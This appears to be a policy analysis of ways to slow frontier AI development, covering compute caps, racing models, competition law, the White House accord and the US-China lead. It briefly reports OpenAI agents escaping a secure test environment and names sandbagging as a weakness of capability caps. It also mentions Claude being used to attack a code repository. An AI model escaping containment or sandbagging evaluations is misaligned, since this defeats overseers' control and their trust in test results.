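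felipecalerof would therefore cap each company's total research compute and tax its use increasingly heavily as the company approached the cap. A company that made a convincing case for its safety could earn a higher cap. A limit on individual training runs would remain as a backstop, because a company can disguise many small experiments as customer service more easily than one enormous run.

Companies could avoid a total cap by splitting themselves into several legal entities. Regulators could roughly estimate a company's research compute by subtracting the compute that serves customers from all the compute it owns, but the estimate would be too low if the company mislabeled research as serving customers. The cap would also bind the leaders first and let followers catch up, which could leave more companies with dangerous models. And published research would continue to spread better methods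 to everyone.

### When to begin

The AI Futures Project is confident that strong limits should be in place once AI fully automates software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for this range from 2027 to 2030. Some members think imposing strong limits now would clearly do good on balance, while others expect little or no benefit. All would start a moderate trial at once, and they particularly favour a safety floor of 5% to 20%, because it would bring direct benefits and people need practice with the publication rules.

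felipecalerof thinks about timing in terms of a "critical window", a range of capability in which preparation achieves the most but the models are not yet seriously dangerous. A short pause before the window merely postpones it, and the accumulated chips and methods may then carry the developer through it faster. A useful slowdown has to start before the window and continue until the preparation is done.

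Nobody knows exactly where the window begins, which is a reason to prefer a limit that regulators can tighten or loosen. A long slowdown also becomes harder to enforce as training gets cheaper and each company has more to gain by cheating.

Waiting until the danger is obvious is also risky, because the government might lose interest, or experts might still be arguing about whether AI had automated software engineering when something more dangerous arrived. This worry is realistic, since Anthropic told investors that it had noticed its own acceleration late. Starting early gives auditors practice and sets a precedent.

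But early limits mostly lengthen the period before the takeoff, and they can use up a country's lead. Carlsmith adds that badly judged restraint could provoke a backlash or make the issue more partisan without making anyone safer. A weak trial is less likely to cause these problems than an immediate pause, and it would show whether the auditors can do their job.

Lawmakers could agree on automatic triggers in advance, as felipecalerof suggests. Stricter limits might take effect when AI speeds up a company's researchers by a set factor, or when a set share of its compute goes to models that do research. Officials would not need to win a new political argument in the middle of a takeoff, but they would still depend on the company's internal data.

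### Slowing release and automation

Some harms depend on how fast AI reaches the public, and governments can address these without slowing the frontier. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes a minimum period between major releases. Anyone can see when a company releases a model, so this rule is easier to check than a limit on compute. Regulators would still need a threshold for what counts as a major release, since a company could present a large advance as a minor update.

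Spacing out releases gives schools, employers and security teams time to deal with one model before the next arrives. But development continues between releases, so the public could eventually face a much larger jump. The nine-month rule would reduce this problem by keeping new models out of research as well.

To address mass unemployment, felipecalerof suggests taxing AI use at a rate that rises with a system's capability. A flat tax would also discourage the use of weaker systems that help people do their jobs. The higher rate makes sense only if more capable systems are more likely to replace workers, and felipecalerof would introduce it only if economic data showed this. If job losses depended on total AI use instead, a flat tax would be better, and if there were no such losses, there should be no tax. If either tax were too high, employers would switch to free models that anyone can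 download. A ban on new data centres would avoid this problem at first but would also hold back medical and scientific AI.

A bolder proposal would create a global body, similar to a central bank, to limit AI to automating about 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points of the world economy each year. If AI did 2% of the world's work today, it would take 80 years to reach 50% at the higher rate and 120 years at the lower one. If its share doubled every year, it would get there in less than five years. The proposal uses economic data because they are harder to game than AI tests and everyone understands unemployment.

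The target addresses the problem of absorption directly, but it would be very hard to administer. Statisticians would have to decide how much of an accountant's job AI had automated when the accountant still did the rest, and their figures would arrive months late. A modest world average could hide huge losses in one country or occupation. The proposal also leaves open how the body would slow automation when the figure rose too fast.

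### Which limit for which harm

felipecalerof's general advice is to act at the stage where the harm arises, and to use caps for harms that may appear suddenly and taxes for those that grow gradually. Applied to the limits above, this gives roughly the following matches.

| Harm | Most suitable limit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control inside a company | Cap on research compute or the nine-month rule, with a safety floor | Hidden or mislabelled research |
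| Cyberattacks using a new model | Staged release, with early access for defenders | Theft, and rival models that anyone can download |
| Help with biological weapons | Cap on capability until safeguards work | Sandbagging and cheaper training |
| Rapid job losses | Tax that rises with capability | Untaxed downloadable models |
| Schools and agencies falling behind | Minimum time between releases | Large advances presented as updates |

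A government worried about both jobs and loss of control would need more than one of these limits. A tax on AI services could even push a company to move chips from customers to research, because serving customers would earn less. The customer floor would prevent that, but it would also make companies sell more AI services while the government was trying to slow job losses.

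## Why companies do not slow down on their own

Governments would have to impose most of these limits. Companies could also hold back on their own, and some of their leaders say they would like to. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would favour a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), uses this exchange to introduce the problem that each company would rather slow down, but only if its rivals do the same.

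Rival companies have two reasons to go faster than they would jointly choose. One is the reward for being first. Karpf notes that Anthropic has spoken of a potential market of $30 trillion. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the company's draft share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The other reason is that each company keeps the gains from its own speed but bears only part of the danger it adds.

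### The original racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that can get ahead by neglecting safety. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c − s* builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at *1 − e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

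Suppose there are *n* teams, none of which knows anyone's capability, including its own. All choose the same *s*, so each wins with probability *1/n*. If one team then cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, two things change:

1. Its chance of winning rises by *ε/μ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s × e*, so it gains *ε × s × e/μ*.
2. If it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by *ε*. That costs it *ε/n*.

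Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at a safety level of *s = μ/(e × n)*. If that number exceeds 1, they keep full safety. With *μ* at 1.5, two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) choose a safety level of 0.75, and five choose 0.3. The table also covers teams that know their own capability or everyone's, using the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

| Probability of disaster (*μ* = 1.5) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
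|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Enmity between teams always raises the danger, and adding more teams usually does. More surprisingly, the danger also rises when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety precautions to stay ahead.

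In this model, teams rush only to win the prize, so when *e* is 0, every team takes full precautions. Real companies also want their income sooner, even without rivals, so how careful they are depends partly on who bears the risk.

### The prize and the shared risk

Gan includes both forces in the takeoff scenario described earlier. Each of three companies chooses what share of its compute to use for capability research, while safety research stays at 5%. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys the business of all three. Otherwise, one company wins commercial leadership, and finishing earlier improves its odds. A company that finishes a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three tie.

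Gan compares this race with a common rule, a single research share for all three companies that maximises their combined expected payoff. The difference lies in how much safety a month of delay must bring before anyone accepts it. The three companies together lose only what it costs to receive their profits a month later, so they accept a month that lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.0025. A racing company accepts it only if the reduction is at least

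*N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π*

Here *N* is the number of companies, *r* the monthly discount rate of 0.0025, *κ* the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning (0.075), and *π* the prize's share of the industry's total value (one half). The company counts only a third of the hazard, so the first term is 0.0075. The months it loses to its rivals add another 0.075. A racing company would therefore accept a month of delay only if it cut the hazard by about 0.083, which is 33 times what the group would require. It would refuse a delay that cut the hazard by 0.05, even though the three companies together would gain 20 times what they would lose by waiting.

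| | Research share | Takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts all the risk its own research adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| No prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Removing the prize first closes 63 of the 69 points between the race and the common rule, or 91%. If each company first had to count all the risk its own research adds, the probability would fall to 33%, and removing the prize afterwards would close only 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A company that bears a third of the risk gives three times as much weight to every private gain from speed, including the prize. Averaged over both orders, removing the prize closes 65% of the gap.

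With a starting risk of 25%, that average falls to 44%, so the shared risk becomes the larger factor. The gap shrinks to 21 points.

These percentages rest on an assumption that racing companies spend half their compute on research. Gan chose the value of *κ* that would make them do so, rather than measuring how strongly the market rewards a head start. No value works if the starting risk is below about 12%, because impatience and the shared hazard alone would then push companies to spend more than half. Surveyed AI researchers typically put the risk below that, at 5% to 10%. No value works for a takeoff shorter than about 13 months either. The direction of the result is more certain than its size, because a race is faster than the common rule in every case Gan reports.

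More companies usually make the race worse. In the model, two companies would spend 11% on research and face a 53% risk, while four would spend 95%, the maximum allowed, and face an 81% risk. This suggests that promoting strong competition can conflict with slowing progress at the frontier.

The 69-month delay is also not a recommendation, because the common rule is based only on the interests of the three companies. It leaves out the customers who wait and everyone else a catastrophe would harm. It also doesn't account for foreign rivals. If those rivals limit the delay to a year, the risk is still 47% even with perfect coordination.

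### When one company holds back

Suppose only one of the three companies adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06%. Its rivals slow down a little, cutting their research shares from 50% to 35%, because extra speed gains them less when a competitor has fallen behind. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as if all three adopted the limit. By Gan's formulas, the restrained company's chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 1%.

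Milder restraint reduces a company's chance of winning by less, but it also reduces the risk by less. A company that cuts its research share to 10% on its own lowers the risk for everyone from 75% to 68%, and its chance of winning falls to about 19%. A common rule holding every company to 10% would have lowered the risk to 52%. If the prize were smaller relative to the rest of each company's business, rivals could even respond to slight restraint by speeding up.

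A voluntary pledge by all three to slow down would not last either, because each would gain by speeding up again. But companies in Gan's model choose one research share and keep it throughout, so none can respond to its rivals. The model therefore leaves out a possible source of restraint, the fear of setting off a race.

### Publishing every finding

Complete openness would remove both forces without a speed limit. If every company published its capability findings immediately, all would work from the same frontier and arrive together, so no company could get ahead through research. Each company's research would also move everyone's models closer to danger, and the company would weigh that whole danger against the benefit of arriving sooner. In Gan's model, companies then slow to the same pace as under the common rule.

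In practice, publication is neither immediate nor complete. A company that releases its findings six months late has a six-month head start, and any research it keeps private restores the incentive to race. Gan also leaves out that publication would give the findings to foreign developers, so a government that wanted to preserve a national lead could hardly choose this method.

### What rivals can see

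*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that respond to each other and choose their speed at every moment. A safety threshold, representing alignment research and the readiness of institutions, rises steadily but more slowly than a company can advance its AI. There is no danger while the best AI model stays at or below the threshold. Above it, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

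Pacing here means advancing at exactly the threshold speed. The threat of a permanent race can keep two companies pacing. Each paces as long as the other does, and both race forever after the first breach. Whether the threat works depends on how dangerous racing would be.

- When the danger is low, racing pays whatever the rival does, and lasting cooperation fails.
- At a middling level, both racing and pacing can sustain themselves.
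- When the danger is high, permanent racing breaks down, because even a company whose rival never slows gains by holding back for a while.

In the middle range, both companies would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about alone, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. In one example, a leader that slows until its rival catches up loses about 1.5% of its expected value if the rival then keeps racing.

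Companies in this model care only about their own profits. They hold back because a disaster would ruin them, so a danger that is intolerable for society may still be too small to restrain them. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also counted others' losses.

Secrecy makes cheating more attractive. If a new model stays hidden inside a company for some time before release, a company that starts racing can use that time to build a lead that is permanent by the time its rival notices. The table applies their formula to made-up numbers: a year of full-speed progress multiplies a company's own profits by 2.7 and its rival's by 0.45, the threshold rises at half of full speed, and companies discount future profits by 30% a year.

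| Hazard per year above the threshold | Longest secrecy at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | pacing never lasts |
| 0.12 | 3 months |
| 0.15 | 7 months |
| 0.20 | 14 months |
| 0.50 or more | any length |

Embedded evaluators could shorten the period of secrecy, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest METR for this role. A company might welcome them out of self-interest, because rivals have less reason to race if they can see that the company is pacing itself.

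Whether companies stop depends on how much they trust each other, as well as how well they can observe each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, a company that stops can never restart, and Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that a rival is irrational and will never stop. If companies trust each other too little, they race until disaster strikes. Faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each company prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Once detection is fast enough, stopping first becomes safe again.

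This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that ignorance was safer. In their model, teams choose once and cannot react to each other, so information only helps them judge when a risk might be worth taking. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can punish a rival that cheats, but only if they can see what it is doing. Both results could hold in practice. An evaluator who certified that a company was keeping to an agreed limit would help sustain the agreement, while one who published a ranking of unreleased models might encourage a company close behind the leader to cut corners.

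### Anthropic's promises

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. The decision fits the theory, since a company that stops alone gives up most of its chance of leading and removes only part of the danger. It also fits the company's reason for building frontier AI. Amodei argues that not building it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless, so Anthropic has looked for a middle way.

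Critics accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, made this charge on 18 November and called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web. The organisers also cite the February decision. Signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, along with some people who want AI to advance faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

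The racing models support the critics on a narrow point. A promise to slow down is weak protection if the company can withdraw it when competition makes it expensive to keep, which is also when the promise matters most. The models do not show whether Anthropic is sincere, because a company that truly wanted a slower race could behave the same way as an insincere one.

Anthropic has still accepted some delay on its own, including at least six weeks before pre-training its next model. If that put the company six weeks behind, its chance of winning would fall only from 33% to 31% under Gan's formula. A company can accept delays this short, but it would take far longer ones to change the risk much.

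Anthropic could keep its promise to host embedded evaluators without slowing down. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called such access the key step for verifying any commitment to pace, and that OpenAI matched the promise the same day.

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best indication so far of what such access can achieve. It revealed an acceleration that outsiders could not have measured, but Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence, so neither the public nor a rival could check the finding.

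Evaluators who may not disclose a breach leave a serious gap for pacing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint lasts because rivals learn of a breach in time to respond, and an evaluator who keeps it confidential does not help them learn sooner. Evaluators could solve this by publishing only whether a company had kept to its limit, while keeping the company's methods secret. But no such limit exists yet, and each company still grants outside access on its own terms.

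### Competition law

If restraint works mainly when every company shares it, the companies have reason to agree on a limit, but American law makes that risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn "naked" restraints, such as price fixing, without a detailed inquiry. They judge many other kinds of cooperation by the "rule of reason", under which they examine the effects on competition. Courts could see a pact to improve products more slowly as an agreement to offer customers less.

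In his essay, Amodei anticipated the antitrust problem and called for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. On 18 September, six days after the essay appeared, four consumers filed a class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint based almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as acceptance. They also cite Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and a statement by his policy chief, Chris Lehane, that the company had already worked with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

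The plaintiffs say a slower pace makes their subscriptions less valuable. They argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead, and they want triple damages and an order to stop. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake or object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

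The case may fail, because companies can support the same idea in public without agreeing to act on it. But it still gives their lawyers a reason to keep them from discussing speed at all.

In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust specialists whether Congress should solve this with an exemption from antitrust law. Most rejected an exemption, but many wanted guidance, such as a "business review letter", in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan. One panelist recalled that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The panel was small and chosen by a business lobby, so it may not represent the profession, but its reluctance is notable because many large companies would benefit from looser rules.

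Guidance may not be enough for an agreement on speed. One panellist pointed to the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*, where engineers had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous. An agreement on how to test models looks much easier to defend than one on how slowly to improve them, which restricts competition by design. Gan adds that pacing differs from an agreement on prices or output, but says his model does not prove that an exemption would be harmless.

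Some opponents distrust the request for a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse" and look for ways to structure safety talks until Washington takes the lead. A US waiver also would not protect the companies in Europe, where Constantin reports that they have nobody to ask for one.

A company does not need an antitrust waiver to slow down alone. OpenAI, for example, paused training for a second time in September after its agents again escaped a secure test environment, according to a headline in Fortune. Companies also don't need a waiver to obey a speed limit enacted by Congress. But competition law obstructs private agreements on a common limit. Because restraint by one company achieves little, this strengthens the case for legislation, which could also bind a company that refused to join an agreement.

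### The White House accord

The government's main response so far leaves speed alone. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred term for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, the signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of control:

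1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also keep models from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

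The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties, and does not limit how fast anyone may develop AI. Gan notes that companies need not publish their audits. The accord says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

Trump compared the accord to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Huang argued that trust and innovation do not conflict, because "safety is how trust is earned". Amodei signed too, but called the accord only "a start", according to Basu.

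Huang's argument is strongest for failures that customers can see. A company whose agents break into other people's computers may lose business, so it has its own reason to prevent that. The argument is weaker for a catastrophe that would destroy every company, because a rival's mistake would destroy a careful company too. An independent board committee does not solve this problem if its members answer to shareholders, who also bear only part of the risk.

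The accord could still make AI safer. Suppose its audits made safety research a quarter more productive. In Gan's scenario, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the companies kept their present speed. But the lower risk would make racing more attractive, so they would raise their research share from 50% to 61%, and the probability would fall only to 66%.

If the audits led every company to spend 25% of its compute on safety, as it would under a safety floor, faster research would also cancel part of the benefit. The risk would then be 53.6%, compared with 4.1% if a common rule also limited speed. Even if Congress made all four layers of the accord compulsory, each company would still be free to choose its own pace.

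## How long one country can slow down alone

Congress could hold every American company to one speed limit, but Chinese companies would not have to obey it. The US government gives this as its main reason for not slowing down. On 13 September, the day after Amodei published his essay, President Trump said the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he also blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings about AI. The objection is serious, but a country with a lead can slow down for a while before a rival catches up. How long depends largely on where the rival's progress comes from.

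### The lead and the time needed to close it

A country's lead is how long ago it was where its rival is now. Catch-up time is how long the rival would need to draw level if the leader stopped, and it can be much longer. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up, because much of its progress comes from leakage. Chinese companies train models on the outputs of American ones (distillation) and use methods that American researchers discovered. If the Americans stopped, Chinese companies would soon have little left to copy.

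People who disagree about pacing give similar figures for the US lead over China. In June, David Sacks put it at six to nine months (Moriarty 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*), while Fist and colleagues estimated about eight. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind. Catch-up time is far less certain, because the leading country has never stopped and nobody has seen how fast the follower would close the gap. The figure of a year is the AI Futures Project's judgment.

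### A follower that copies

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a foreign follower to his takeoff scenario. Each month the follower advances by

*own research + δ × gap*

where *δ* is the fraction of the remaining gap that leakage closes in a month. In a made-up example, the follower is 100 points behind, its own research adds 3.4 points a month, and leakage closes 13% of the gap. It therefore advances 16.4 points a month, and if the leader has been moving at the same speed, the follower is about six months behind. The table shows what happens if the leader then halts.

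| Months since the halt | Remaining gap | Follower's speed per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 points | 16.4 points |
| 3 | 59 points | 11.1 points |
| 6 | 32 points | 7.5 points |
| 9 | 13 points | 5.1 points |
| 12 | about 0 | 3.4 points |

The follower closes two thirds of the gap in the first six months and needs another six to close the rest, because leakage slows as the gap shrinks. In general, catch-up time is *ln(1 + u)/δ*, where *u* is the ratio of the follower's progress from leakage to its progress from its own research when the leader halts. Here *u* is 13/3.4, or 3.8, which gives 12 months.

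In Gan's full scenario, research on both sides also speeds up as models improve. The follower starts six months behind, gets 81% of its initial progress from leakage, and catches a halted leader after 12 months. Gan calculated the 81% from the AI Futures Project's figures for the lead and the catch-up time, rather than measuring it. In the simpler version with constant research speed, a 12-month catch-up implies a leakage share of 94% if the lead is four months and 58% if it is eight.

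If Chinese companies depend less on copying, the year shrinks. Gan keeps the six-month lead and lets the follower do more of its own research:

| Share of initial progress from leakage | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 7.6 months |
| None | 6.0 months |

The first row assumes that the follower's own research achieves only what the leader could achieve with 1.7% of its chips. That seems low given Brookings' report that Alibaba alone plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, so the one-year estimate may be optimistic.

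### Slowing without stopping

A leader that continues some research can stay in first place longer than one that stops. When the two countries are level, the follower has nothing to copy and must rely on its own research, which in Gan's scenario runs at 13.1% of the leader's full speed. A leader that moves at least that fast never loses first place. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so matching the follower takes only 0.131², or 1.7%, of the chips the leader would normally use for research. This lowers research's share of all the leader's chips from the usual 50% to 0.86%.

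If a compute floor leaves 5% for capability research, that share is well above this minimum. Gan's three racing companies would choose for themselves a shared rule that sets the research share at 0.06%. That is far below the minimum, and the follower would overtake them after about 14 months.

A leading country can stay ahead and still lose most of its margin. With a research share of 5%, catch-up time falls from 12 months to a low of 4.5 months. The government would then have much less time to react to bad news about its rival, and little of its lead left to use for a full stop later.

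A country that loses the lead for a while can still finish first. In Gan's scenario, a leader that paused for 36 months would fall behind but still complete the takeoff first, at month 39.6. Its stock of chips would have grown 64-fold during the pause, while the follower, with nobody left to copy, would have advanced slowly. This result depends on the same assumption of a weak follower. Even a temporary Chinese lead could also matter a great deal if China could use it before the takeoff ended, for example in cyberattacks. Part of the disagreement over slowing down is about whether a country needs to be ahead at every moment or only at the end.

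### Domestic rules that raise global risk

An uncontrollable AI would threaten Americans whichever country built it. Gan therefore calculates the probability of a catastrophe anywhere, assuming that the follower races at full speed and gains safety knowledge at half the leader's usual rate. He also assumes that the danger ends everywhere once one country completes the takeoff, perhaps because that country can defend against the other's systems.

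| Leader's policy | Catastrophe anywhere | Starting with the leader | Starting with the follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% |
| 12-month pause, freed chips to safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% |
| Floors leaving 5% for research, with 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% |
| Safety floor of 25%, taken from customers | 57% | 41% | 16% |
| 12-month pause, all chips to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% |
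| Age rule for models used in research | 87% | 51% | 36% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% |

Some rows differ from their totals by a point because of rounding. The pause with safety research does best, but it uses up the leader's whole lead, so the follower has just caught up when the leader restarts.

Surprisingly, the risk ceiling and the age rule, shown in the last two rows, both raise the global risk above that of an unrestrained race when a follower is racing. If there were no follower, the risk ceiling would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the age rule would lower it to 68%.

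A risk ceiling hardly affects a developer early in the takeoff but slows it sharply near the end, when models are most dangerous. The follower nearly closes the gap during this slowdown, and catch-up time falls to 1.5 months. Both countries then have extremely capable models, but the follower knows much less about making its models safe. The age rule also causes most of its delay late in the takeoff, though the version Gan tests seems much stricter than the proposed nine months. That version lowers the leader's own risk by as much as the 21-month rule in his earlier comparison.

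Compute floors spread the delay over the whole takeoff. More of the extra time passes while neither country's models are very dangerous, and the leader gets through the last stretch fairly quickly. Much of the benefit comes from the safety research that the floors require. If safety research stays at its usual 5% of compute, the best fixed research share is 2.5%, and the global risk is still 57%. Tighter floors can also increase the risk. Cutting research to 0.85% raises the global risk to 67%, nearly all of it from the follower.

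This result conflicts with the AI Futures Project's preference for slowing down late in the takeoff, when a month of safety work achieves the most. The project's argument holds for a country that has no close rival, or whose rival also slows down. A country with a racing rival just behind it should do more of its slowing down early. The group partly recognises this problem. It notes that spending more time at low capability leaves less for competitors to steal, and that short-term risk assessments could miss this benefit.

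If finishing first does not remove the danger from the follower, the global risk rises to 99% at full speed, 94% with the 12-month pause and 86% with the floors. The risk with the pause would fall from 94% to 47% if the follower adopted half of the leader's safety progress. A rule requiring American companies to publish their safety research could therefore protect Americans from Chinese models as well as American ones.

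### Chinese models and open weights

Chinese models are often cheaper to use than advanced American ones and, by some measures, just as capable, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026). But according to Brookings, American models clearly lead on many benchmarks, from mathematics to long tasks carried out by AI agents.

Comparisons of released models can be misleading during a slowdown. When a company holds back its new models, as Anthropic did in the autumn of 2026, the gap between its released models and its competitors' can narrow even while the gap between their best internal models stays the same.

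Several Chinese companies, including Moonshot, publish their models' weights, the numbers needed to run them. Castillo and Chan note that China's leader, Xi Jinping, promotes the country as a pioneer of open-source AI. A slowdown in the United States may delay the next open release by giving Chinese companies less to copy, but people would keep the models they already have.

American companies could also lose customers. Many users do not need the most capable model, so if American models did not improve for a year, more users might decide that a cheaper Chinese model was good enough.

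### Chip controls and copying

The United States can lengthen catch-up time by slowing the follower's own research or by reducing leakage. Gan's formula gives a simple rule for small changes:

- Cutting the follower's own research by 10% adds about 10% of the lead.
- Cutting leakage by 10% adds about 10% of the difference between catch-up time and the lead.

With a lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12, each adds about 0.6 months. If the lead is really four months, reducing leakage helps twice as much as slowing research, and if it is eight, the reverse is true. Larger changes in the full scenario give these results:

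| Change | Catch-up time | Global risk after the longest pause that keeps the lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 29% |
| Growth of the follower's research capacity halved | 13.3 months | 24% |
| Follower's own research slowed by 25% | 13.5 months | 24% |
| Leakage halved | 14.9 months | 18% |

Chip controls mainly affect a rival's own research. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei, in his September essay, asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. He also called for action against smuggling and against Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad, which lets them use advanced chips without importing any.

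If such controls halved China's own research, catch-up time in the made-up example would rise from 12 months to between 16 and 17 months. The real effect could be smaller, because Chinese companies may find other chips, or larger, because Gan's equation treats copying as needing no compute. A company needs chips to train a model on another model's answers.

Most estimates of leakage come from its victims. In February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fake accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. In September the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. Castillo and Chan report that China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said many AI companies use the technique.

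Anthropic argues that democracies could gain a commanding lead by 2028 through tighter chip controls, curbs on distillation and faster adoption of AI. The Decoder puts that lead at 12 to 24 months. This would allow a much longer slowdown than the present lead does, but the forecast comes from a company that would profit from weaker Chinese competitors.

### Why racing may not preserve the lead

The argument for racing assumes that a company which builds a powerful model can prevent others from stealing it. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to protect their models against a foreign state, so if they raced to superhuman AI, China might steal it almost immediately. *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that a cybersecurity start-up used Claude to attack OpenAI's code repository in September. A government's intelligence service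 would have far greater resources than a start-up.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a company races and finishes with a six-month lead, but there is a 70% chance that a rival state steals the model at once. Its expected lead is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 months. If the company gives up three months of its lead to improve security, which cuts the chance of theft to 20%, its expected lead is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 months. Slowing down then leaves it further ahead on average. Racing would be better if the original chance of theft were below 60%.

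This argument works only if companies spend the time on security and the work succeeds. A thief also needs enough chips to run the stolen model widely and to build on it, so chip controls would preserve part of the American advantage even after a theft.

### Keeping the lead or spending it

Opponents of a slowdown see it as unilateral disarmament. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that President Trump considers leadership in AI central to the competition with China, and that he and his allies dismiss the industry's warnings as overblown or self-serving. Trump has also called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts this phrase with Xi Jinping's position. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, accepts that some guardrails are needed but says that losing the American edge would threaten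 national security.

Their strongest argument is that the evidence on how long China would need to catch up is weak. If it needed six months instead of twelve, a government that planned a year's pause would lose its lead halfway through. That government might not notice in time, because China could keep its best models secret.

The administration has been less consistent about who may slow down. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told companies that they could stop if they believed their technology was unsafe, as Sacks had dared them to. But if all the leading American companies followed this advice, China would catch up just as fast as under a government order. The advice makes sense as an objection to regulation, or as a test of the companies' sincerity, but it conflicts with the view that America cannot risk slowing down.

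Supporters of pacing reply that a lead is useful because it gives a country time to be careful. The AI Futures Project would have the United States slow down even without a promise from China, and speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. It thinks China might follow the American example because China also wants AI to be safe. If China did not, the United States would still gain experience that could help with a later agreement. Amodei similarly argues that coordination among companies could provide time for safety work without sacrificing the American lead.

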